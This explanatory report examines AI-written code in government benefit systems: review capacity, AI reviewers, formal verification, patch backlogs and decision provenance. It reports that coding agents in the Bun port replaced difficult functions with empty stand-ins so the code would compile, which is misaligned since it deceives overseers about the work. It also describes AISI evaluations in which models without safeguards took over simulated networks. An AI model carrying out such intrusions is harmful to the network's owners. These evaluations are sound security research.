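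In March 2025, WIRED reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team President Trump had set up that January, planned to move the agency off COBOL within months. A later plan allowed three years and about $1 billion, or about $17 per line of COBOL. Judging by the cost of Vals AI's tasks, the AI that writes the code would account for very little of that.

Checking the translation of 60 million lines of COBOL by hand would take roughly 300,000 hours, or about 188 years of one person's work, if staff checked 200 lines of the original an hour and each worked 1,600 hours a year. The agency would need 375 people working on it full time to finish in six months, or about 63 to finish in three years, and they would have to understand COBOL, the new language and the benefit rules. The agency could check less of the code by hand if it relied more on tests and on running the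 old and new systems in parallel, but it could not skip the parallel running.

Parallel running also needs time because some rules apply only once a year. When the agency raises benefits in line with prices each year, it rounds each person's basic monthly amount down to the nearest ten cents, then rounds the final payment down to a whole dollar. A retired worker with a basic amount of $1,234.20 and no deductions would receive $1,341 a month after increases of 3.2%, 2.5% and 2.8%, the rates for the three years to December 2025. A translated program that failed to round the basic amount between increases would pay $1,342, but its payments would be correct after the first two increases, so the error would appear only in the third year.

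| Step | Rounding after each increase | Rounding only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| After 3.2% | $1,273.60 | $1,273.6944 |
| After 2.5% | $1,305.40 | $1,305.5368 |
| After 2.8% | $1,341.90 | $1,342.0918 |
| Monthly payment | $1,341 | $1,342 |

A translation that rounds only at the end can overpay a recipient by a dollar a month. The two versions of the code would look almost the same, and comparing ordinary monthly payments based on amounts already stored in the database would not reveal the error, because the increases are calculated only in December. A project that began in spring and went live in autumn would never run the increases alongside the old system unless staff replayed earlier years. A three-year project would include at least two Decembers.

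Even on schedule, a three-year programme that started after March 2025 could not finish before 2028.

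## How changes are checked before release

Parallel running works only when the old and new programs should give the same answers. When a legislature raises the weekly maximum, the old program gives wrong answers for everyone the change affects, so the agency has to check the new code in other ways. Testers can run it on chosen claims, and reviewers, human or AI, can read it. For a few important rules, engineers can also prove mathematically that the program always follows them.

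Each kind of check has its own weakness. Tests miss cases that nobody thought of. Human reviewers get tired, and an AI reviewer may overlook whatever the AI author overlooked. A proof covers every case, but it shows only that the code follows the rule as somebody wrote it down, which may differ from the law.

### What tests leave out

Each test tries only one set of inputs, and twenty yes-or-no conditions in a benefit calculation can combine in 2^20 ways, or just over a million. A tester can try each condition both ways with a few dozen claims, but that leaves nearly all the combinations untried. Most of those combinations are harmless, but the faults that testing misses tend to need two or three unusual conditions at once, such as a seasonal worker with children whose claim spans a change in the law.

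In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 fix 500 real bugs in Python projects, where the average fix changes only two functions and 14 lines. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result for some input.

### How long people need to read the code

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines, and advises keeping each review under 200 to 400 lines. The usual advice is to review fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, though some engineers think half that speed is safer. Formal inspection, in which people prepare separately before going through the code together, is slower still. University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, an old lecture slide, gives a rate of 90 to 125 statements an hour and a total of about 40 person-years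 to inspect a million lines.

Recent AI projects are far too big for this kind of checking. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026, its creator ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, using about 64 copies of Claude at a time.

| Reading pace | Original program (535,496 lines) | Lines the port added (1,009,272) |
|---|---|---|
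| 500 lines an hour | 1,071 hours | 2,019 hours |
| 300 lines an hour | 1,785 hours | 3,364 hours |
| 200 lines an hour | 2,677 hours | 5,046 hours |

Someone who read at 500 lines an hour, day and night, for the whole 11 days would have covered 13% of the new code.

An agency would reach the limit of what its staff can review much sooner. Suppose five of its programmers can each spend two hours a day on careful review. At 300 lines an hour, they can review 3,000 lines a day between them. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines of Bun a minute, so it could write that much in under three minutes.

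### How Bun's creator checked the port

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests and did not try to read all the code. The tests run the finished program from outside, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner says he skipped and deleted none of them, and he merged the port only after the suite had passed on all six platforms.

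Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change in separate sessions. They did not see the author's reasoning and were told to find reasons the code was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences and read a lot of the code himself beside the original. When he saw a mistake recur, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point the agents got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. They stopped doing this within hours of a change to the reviewers' instructions.

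Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and broke, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a check that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust leaves it out of the version users receive, so the released program skipped a step it needed. Another came from a placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A benefit system might not hit a limit like that until a surge in claims like the one in 2020.

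Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but his account is credible because it lists the failures in detail and the code is public. The impressive result depended on a test suite that few agencies have. Florida, for example, had few detailed testing records even for its major pandemic changes. Bun's users also report crashes soon after they happen, whereas a claimant whose benefit is a cent short probably never notices.

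### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI alone multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.1.

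The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

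The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than the percentage because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from roughly 11 to roughly 99.

Companies often count reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, as a sign of bad code. Here, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

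The share of changes that are reverted doesn't show that quality held up. Someone has to notice a fault early, because once other work builds on the change, a team will usually write a fix instead of reverting it. Reverts also don't reflect code that has become harder to maintain or a security flaw that nobody has found. At a benefit agency, they would not reveal an error that added a cent to each of half a million payments. As He and colleagues point out, growth in the total number of changes also dilutes the share. The number of reverts per developer still rose, by about 1.4 times.

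Unlike a benefit agency, the company had no limit on AI spending, and its oldest main code dates only from 2012. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. An agency that works mostly on old code may therefore see a smaller increase in changes, at least with the tools available up to April 2026.

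### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers could fill the gap if they were good enough. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a defect that somebody later fixed, so the people who approved it had presumably missed the defect. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way, so a team that judged it by its comments would have overestimated how well it was doing.

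The benchmark counts only one known defect in each pull request, so a reviewer that found a different real bug got no credit for it. The models tested are also several releases old. The researchers advise using AI to help human reviewers, not to decide which changes to accept.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models on a harder problem. They asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Depending on the model and effort setting, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

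Claude Opus 5.5 on high effort did best, at about 12 cents a review. If 167 of every 1,000 patches were wrong, the rate that stronger tests found among patches for Django, Opus's error rates imply that it would stop 91 of the wrong patches and let 76 through. It would also reject about 48 correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. That improvement is worth 12 cents a review, but 91% is far too low for a payment system.

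The true figures may be better. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have specified the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. Opus also reproduced many of Django's official fixes from memory, and it accepted wrong patches more often when its reviews drew on those memories. This problem should matter less with private benefit code.

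### Should the author and reviewer be different models?

A model can catch some of its own mistakes. When the Zurich researchers asked agents to look for flaws, the agents found about 70% of the ones they had copied. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer read it without running any code and returned it unchanged or corrected.

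| Author | Correct with no review | Correct after Claude Opus 4.7's review | Correct after GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs a good deal by reviewing them. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model. A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite the code can also make it worse, so an agency would do better to have reviewers report problems and then test any fix.

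A second review by another company's model may still find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may again come from using a more capable model rather than a different one. This is a small study by one researcher, who could not verify all of the original model's records.

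Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to argue the opposite, unanimously agreed that the security software OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single test showed that it did not. At an agency, a reviewer that says a payment is wrong should therefore have to produce an example claim that shows the error.

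### Proving a rule for every claimant

Formal verification means proving that a program obeys a precisely stated rule for all inputs. Take the rule that nobody's weekly benefit exceeds the maximum. Here it is in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, with every amount in whole cents:

```lean
def weeklyBenefit (wages cap : Nat) : Nat :=
  min (wages / 26) cap

theorem never_above_cap (wages cap : Nat) :
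    weeklyBenefit wages cap ≤ cap :=
  Nat.min_le_right (wages / 26) cap
```

The first two lines are the program. It applies the earlier one-26th formula, drops any fraction of a cent, and pays the result or the cap, whichever is smaller. The next two lines state the rule for every possible wage and cap.

The last line is the proof, which cites a known fact about the smaller of two numbers. In full, the argument is that if the wages divided by 26 are no more than the cap, the program pays that amount, which is within the cap, and otherwise it pays the cap. Lean checks each step and rejects the file if one fails. An official therefore needs to read the rule, but doesn't need to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

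The rule is also too weak. A program that paid everyone nothing would satisfy it. To exclude that, someone has to add that when the cap doesn't apply,

26 × benefit ≤ wages < 26 × (benefit + 1 cent)

For the woman with $9,999.99 in wages, only $384.61 meets the specification, because 26 payments of $384.61 come to $9,999.86 and 26 of $384.62 come to $10,000.12. But if the law says to round to the nearest cent, she should get $384.62, and Lean would still accept the proof even though the program was wrong.

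### How much verified software AI can write

AI is quickly getting better at proofs. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models more than 12,000 ready-made formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs (*A benchmark for vericoding*). The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On a related set of Dafny proofs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

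Those were mostly small, separate problems. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications in total. One specification required every new bank account to start with a balance of zero. The best agent wrote and proved 27 of the projects completely. It proved nothing on the hardest ones, where a rule often depends on several parts of the program, as many benefit rules do.

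Writing a correct specification is now the harder part. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification for each bug, its success rate rose from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

Models write better specifications when the problem is clearly stated. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), AI-written specifications matched the human ones for 150 of 189 textbook-style problems. Another model judged the specifications and approved seven that were wrong, and random testing caught two of those. Human-written specifications also contain mistakes. Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification by hand, yet agents later proved that some could not be satisfied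 and that the reference code violated others.

### Why benefit rules are hard to specify

A bug report usually describes one wrong result. Benefit law is written for people to interpret, so officials have to settle what it means before anyone can prove that code follows it. For example, the specification would have to answer the earlier question of whether a claim "begins" when a woman files or in her first payable week. Other rules require judgement, such as deciding whether someone had good cause to leave a job. For these, a formal specification could only require that a member of staff had recorded a decision.

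The people who know the law also can't usually read Lean, so a programmer or an AI has to translate the specification for them and may introduce further errors. One remedy is to generate worked examples from the specification, including unusual cases, and ask benefits staff whether each payment is right.

An agency could avoid writing a specification by using the old program as one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents search for a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the existing one. Proving a COBOL translation equivalent in this way would catch differences that parallel running did not trigger. But someone would first need an exact mathematical description of how COBOL and the mainframe behave, and the translation would keep the old program's mistakes. The method also would not help check changes made for a new law, because the new program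 is then meant to behave differently.

Even a correct specification covers only part of the system. Ma and colleagues had to assume that the existing functions a fix relied on behaved as described, and they proved the correctness of a translated copy of the fix, not the Python code that would run. In a benefit system, a proof would not show that an employer reported the right wages. The best place to start is probably a small set of rules that are easy to state and would cause serious harm if broken, such as never paying the same claim twice for the same week.

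### What official guidance asks of reviewers

British guidance mostly subjects AI-written code to the same checks as other code. *AI Insights* advises teams to understand all code and have a colleague review it, which would suit hand-written code too. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, updated in March 2026, encourages teams to use AI for work such as refactoring legacy code and adding tests, with human oversight and under the department's existing quality and security standards.

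Defra, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, tells staff to treat AI output like a contribution from an outside supplier, check it against the OWASP Top 10 (a standard list of web security risks), and scan it for passwords before committing it. AI-written code must also pass the same security gates as hand-written code.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes secure development practices that federal agencies draw on. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI is mainly for organisations that build AI models. It does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, on the assumption that all code needs checking before use.

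Equal treatment is a sensible minimum, but it requires enough reviewers. The software company that He and colleagues studied also had human review, yet a third of its changes ended up without any. The researchers advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. For example, an agency could let an AI reviewer and the tests clear a wording change on a help page, but require two people to read any change to the payment calculation, however long the review queue.

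## Finding and patching flaws over a system's life

Some flaws get past every check before release, and they accumulate in a system that runs for thirty years. The number present at any time depends on how fast programmers add flaws and how fast the agency finds and fixes them, and AI speeds up both.

### A simple model

flaws next year = (1 − share found and fixed) × flaws now + new flaws

Suppose programmers make 1,000 changes a year to a benefit system, and each change adds 0.02 flaws on average, or 20 new flaws a year. The agency finds and fixes 20% of the system's flaws each year. If the system has 100 flaws, the agency fixes 20 while programmers add 20, so the total stays at 100. Any other total moves toward 100 over time. In general, the total settles at the number of flaws added each year divided by the share fixed each year, which here is 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100.

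Now suppose AI triples the number of changes. All the cases below start with 100 flaws.

| Case | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, 20% fixed each year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 changes, 20% fixed | 140 | 234 | 279 | 300 |
| 3,000 changes, 60% fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 changes with half as many flaws each, 20% fixed | 110 | 134 | 145 | 150 |
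| 3,000 changes, 20 flaws fixed each year | 140 | 300 | 500 | Never |

To hold the number at 100, the agency has to triple the share of flaws it fixes or cut the flaws in each change by two-thirds. The best models now write fewer flaws than the best models of 2024, though agents also copy old flaws.

The last case is probably the most realistic for a small team. To fix a constant share of its flaws, an agency with three times as many would have to fix three times as many, but its staff may only have time to fix 20 a year. The number of unfixed flaws would then grow by 40 a year without limit.

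The model gives every flaw the same weight, although a flaw in a public claim form matters far more than one in an internal report. An agency also can't count the flaws it hasn't found, so it could only estimate these numbers.

### How long flaws last in old code

If an agency fixes 20% of its flaws a year, and every flaw is equally likely to be fixed, a flaw lasts five years on average and about one in 800 lasts thirty years. Old systems almost certainly hold more very old flaws than that, because people find the obvious flaws early, and those that remain tend to be in code that seldom runs or that everybody is afraid to change.

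Evidence on how long flaws survive is thin and mostly concerns ordinary defects. Among the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked in AI-written commits, the oldest were about as likely to survive as the newest. Florida's staff knew about the repeated overpayments in CONNECT for nearly six years without fixing them. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames the growing danger of cyberattacks on flaws "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

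### How AI changed discovery

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking. The organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually finds five to ten bugs a month, found 75 using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

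Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers whose code governments rely on.

It isn't clear how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from building a working attack on it. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI also found a spike in discovery but could not attribute it to the model. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model.

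The counterexample is curl, a tool for transferring data that many other programs include. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Agencies should therefore be able to find many of the flaws in unscanned code with ordinary models.

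### Reports pile up faster than fixes

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The figures for 2 November 2026 show where the work is delayed.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

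The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, so not every reported flaw went through every earlier stage. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. In late May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, or 14%. Many reports were recent at both points, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Still, the share of flaws fixed did not rise in five months.

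In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. There is good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw, since attackers could use them. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of many findings so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed its account.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is harsher. It counted only 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they answered the report. It also points out that the 94.2% of findings confirmed as real applies only to the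 sixth that outside firms reviewed. VulnCheck's stronger point is about delay. Between September and November, duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600, probably because other people found the same flaws while the reports waited.

Even a correct report takes work to handle. Maintainers have to decide whether it describes a real danger. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and have yet to decide on nine. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, as ordinary bugs. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, writes that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers". He helps maintain Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, and describes having to check that each proposed fix is valid and breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports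 more slowly.

These maintainers are often volunteers, and agencies depend on them. A benefits website might use dozens of open-source components, and the agency can't install a fix that nobody has written. In the model's terms, AI has greatly increased the share of flaws found, but the share fixed depends on people whose numbers have hardly changed.

### Can AI write the patches?

AI can write a fix in minutes, and companies already use it to patch code they own. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source mainly to companies repairing their own code without waiting for a volunteer. It did not say how many of the patches were correct.

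Surikov tested repair on the same short Python programs he used to test first drafts. A second model reviewed each program, and the original model then fixed it using the review and advice on each kind of flaw. In one version of the test, the original model also received reports from two scanners.

| Result after repair | Review only | Review and scanner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in scanner findings | 42% | 57% |
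| Repairs that added at least one new kind of finding | 19.7% | 18.2% |

With both kinds of help, 65% to 75% of the programs had no findings left, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 54% of the first drafts. But the same scanners supplied the reports and scored the repairs, so the model was given exactly what it had to satisfy. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair that broke a program could count as a success.

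The model should also count the flaws that repairs add. Suppose one repair in five adds a flaw, which is close to Surikov's rate, although he counted repairs of whole programs. The agency with 20 new flaws a year then settles at 125 flaws instead of 100, because fixing five flaws removes only four. More repairs are still worth making, provided the agency tests them. An untested repair to the payment calculation could cost claimants more than the original flaw did.

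A fix also has to reach the version an agency runs. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher, discusses security fixes that developers made in a project's main code but left out of a released version. An agency that stays on an old release for stability could install every update offered and still have the flaw. AI makes these gaps much easier to find, which helps attackers as well as agencies.

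### How fast public bodies patch

The best public-sector evidence comes from *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used AI to scan code that departments had already published. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each. Some were already known and contained by other safeguards. Others were critical and could have let an outsider bypass a login or reach private data. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

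At that price, cost is no longer a reason to leave government code unscanned. But the centre did not publish how many days the repairs took or how many of the less serious weaknesses remained. It observed that "Finding isn't the same as fixing" and that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them. The code was also easier to work on than most, because departments had reviewed it before publishing it. A second phase will cover private code.

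The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks searching its own research platform for unsafe settings. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes several real problems that AISI found and fixed. AISI has a modern platform and specialist staff, so this is close to the best a public body can do.

By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency's system on GAO's list has known flaws that will stay open until the agency finishes modernising it, which it plans to do in December 2028. Until then, a better scanner would only add to the number of unfixed flaws.

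### The test network that AI broke into

AISI also measures what AI could do for an attacker. It builds simulated company networks, tells a model to take one over and records how far it gets without help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over all of an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had estimated that the task would take a person 20 hours.

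In December the institute reported on a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

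The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. A real agency might notice the intrusion and stop it. The result still matters for benefit systems because staff usually reach the mainframe through an ordinary office network.

Safeguards on commercial models will not protect agencies for long. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, attackers could have tools of this strength by about mid-2027.

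### Who gains

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the risk depends mainly on how long an agency takes to install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working attacks, so developers have to release fixes faster.

Suppose an agency's suppliers used to publish 100 security fixes a year, and attackers needed 30 days to exploit a published flaw. Now the suppliers publish 300, and attackers need one day. The average number of flaws open to attack at any moment is the number of fixes a year, times the days each flaw can be exploited before the agency installs the fix, divided by 365.

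| Agency installs a fix after | Open flaws before | Open flaws now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 11 |
| 90 days | 16 | 73 |

An agency that takes two weeks to install fixes used to be safe from these attacks but no longer is. One that tests every patch for three months was already exposed, and its exposure is now more than four times worse. Only an agency that installs fixes within a day is no worse off, and it benefits from having fewer flaws left in its software.

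So far, attacks have risen more slowly than patches. In September and again in early November, British officials saw record patching without a matching rise in attacks. But on 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness, so ordinary precautions still work where organisations take them.

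Attackers also have more freedom to use the tools, as Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a server, but if an agency's agent crashes the payment system on a Thursday night, a million people may be without money on Friday.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An agency can reduce exposure even for a mainframe it cannot fix, by limiting which machines can connect to it. Patching within hours is harder, because agencies test patches slowly, with good reason.

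However, most security patches should leave every payment unchanged, so staff can check them overnight by running the old and patched versions in parallel. An agency that builds the tools for this once can reuse them for every later patch, and AI can write much of the code. The agency would still need to watch the patched system closely and keep the previous version ready to restore.

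## Tracing a decision back to the law and the code

An agency that installs security fixes within hours may run dozens of versions of its benefit system in a year. If a claimant appeals a refusal six months later, staff have to find out which version produced the decision and which rule it applied. They also have to show who or what wrote that version, who approved it, and whether it matched the law on the day of the decision. In the United States, the Social Security Act requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny, and that is hard to do if the agency can't explain its program.

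Code provenance is the record of who or what wrote each change, when, with which tool, and who approved it. Tracing a decision back to the law and the code also depends on what the program saved when it made the decision and on what officials wrote down about the law.

### One refused claim

Suppose a state raises the minimum past earnings for unemployment benefit from $4,000 to $4,800 "for claims beginning on or after 1 July". A warehouse worker who earned $4,500 files on 28 June. His first payable week starts on 5 July, and the system rejects his claim.

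His appeal starts with the decision log. If the program saved the figures it compared, staff can see his wages of $4,500 and the limit of $4,800. If it saved only the reason "insufficient wages", nobody can tell which limit it used. The log should also hold the program's version number, so that staff can find the release and then the change that introduced the new limit. In this example, a coding agent wrote that change in ten minutes under the account of the programmer who approved it.

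The request to the agent repeated the wording of the law, which is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier example of a new weekly maximum. The agent compared 1 July with the first payable week, so it refused a man who qualifies if a claim begins on the day it is filed. Nobody noticed that the law could be read two ways, so nobody recorded a choice between the readings.

| What the agency must show | Record it needs | Effect of AI authorship |
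|---|---|---|
| Which rule decided the claim | Decision log with inputs, limit and version | Helps a little, since an agent can add logging to old programs cheaply |
| Which code was running | Signed build linked to a commit | Hurts if faster changes produce more versions than staff keep track of |
| Who or what wrote and approved it | Commit history, agent's session log, review | Hurts if only the programmer's name appears, helps if the agency keeps the log |
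| Whether it matched the law | Official's decision and tests for the clause | Hurts if the agent picks a reading silently, helps if it drafts a test for every clause |

A human programmer could have made the same silent choice, though the agency might still be able to ask her why.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Two well-documented failures show what happens when these links break. Neither involved AI-written code.

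The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided unemployment claims and looked for fraud. It made fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the state's unemployment agency has acknowledged that about 20,000 of the people accused in that period were innocent, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the cases the state first re-examined were wrong.

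Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 further findings, and those were often wrong too. By May 2017, reviewers had re-examined 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). When the agency finished that August, it had reversed about 44,000 of the more than 62,000 cases it reviewed (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017).

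Employers report wages by the quarter, and the agency traced 72% of the reversals it had made by May to its practice of spreading each total evenly across the weeks. A hypothetical worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spreading his $6,000 over all 13 weeks gives $461.54 a week, so he appears to have earned money in seven weeks for which he truthfully reported none.

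A complete commit history would not have exposed this mistake, because the program did the arithmetic the agency intended. The fault was in the link between the rule and the law, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff involvement didn't help much either, because a person applying a bad rule gets the same answer as the program. Some of the 44,000 reversals may have let off people who did cheat, because the agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't.

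Most people accused of fraud never got as far as asking how the agency reached its finding. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises two state audits from 2016. The first found that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time. The second found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. None of the 62,000 cases in the later review had been appealed.

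MiDAS also had the opposite gap, a legal rule that no code implemented. In its response to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that nobody had programmed MiDAS to handle fraud over eligibility for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, such as false documents, or to impose the penalties for it. An auditor who only traces code back to the law will miss a rule that was never programmed, so somebody also has to go through the law clause by clause and look for the code that implements it.

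### The Post Office's Horizon records

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon reported shortfalls that didn't exist, the Post Office demanded the money and took many of them to court. It wrongly prosecuted about 1,000, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. More than 10,000 people are seeking compensation, and the public inquiry found that at least 13 deaths may be linked to the scandal, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

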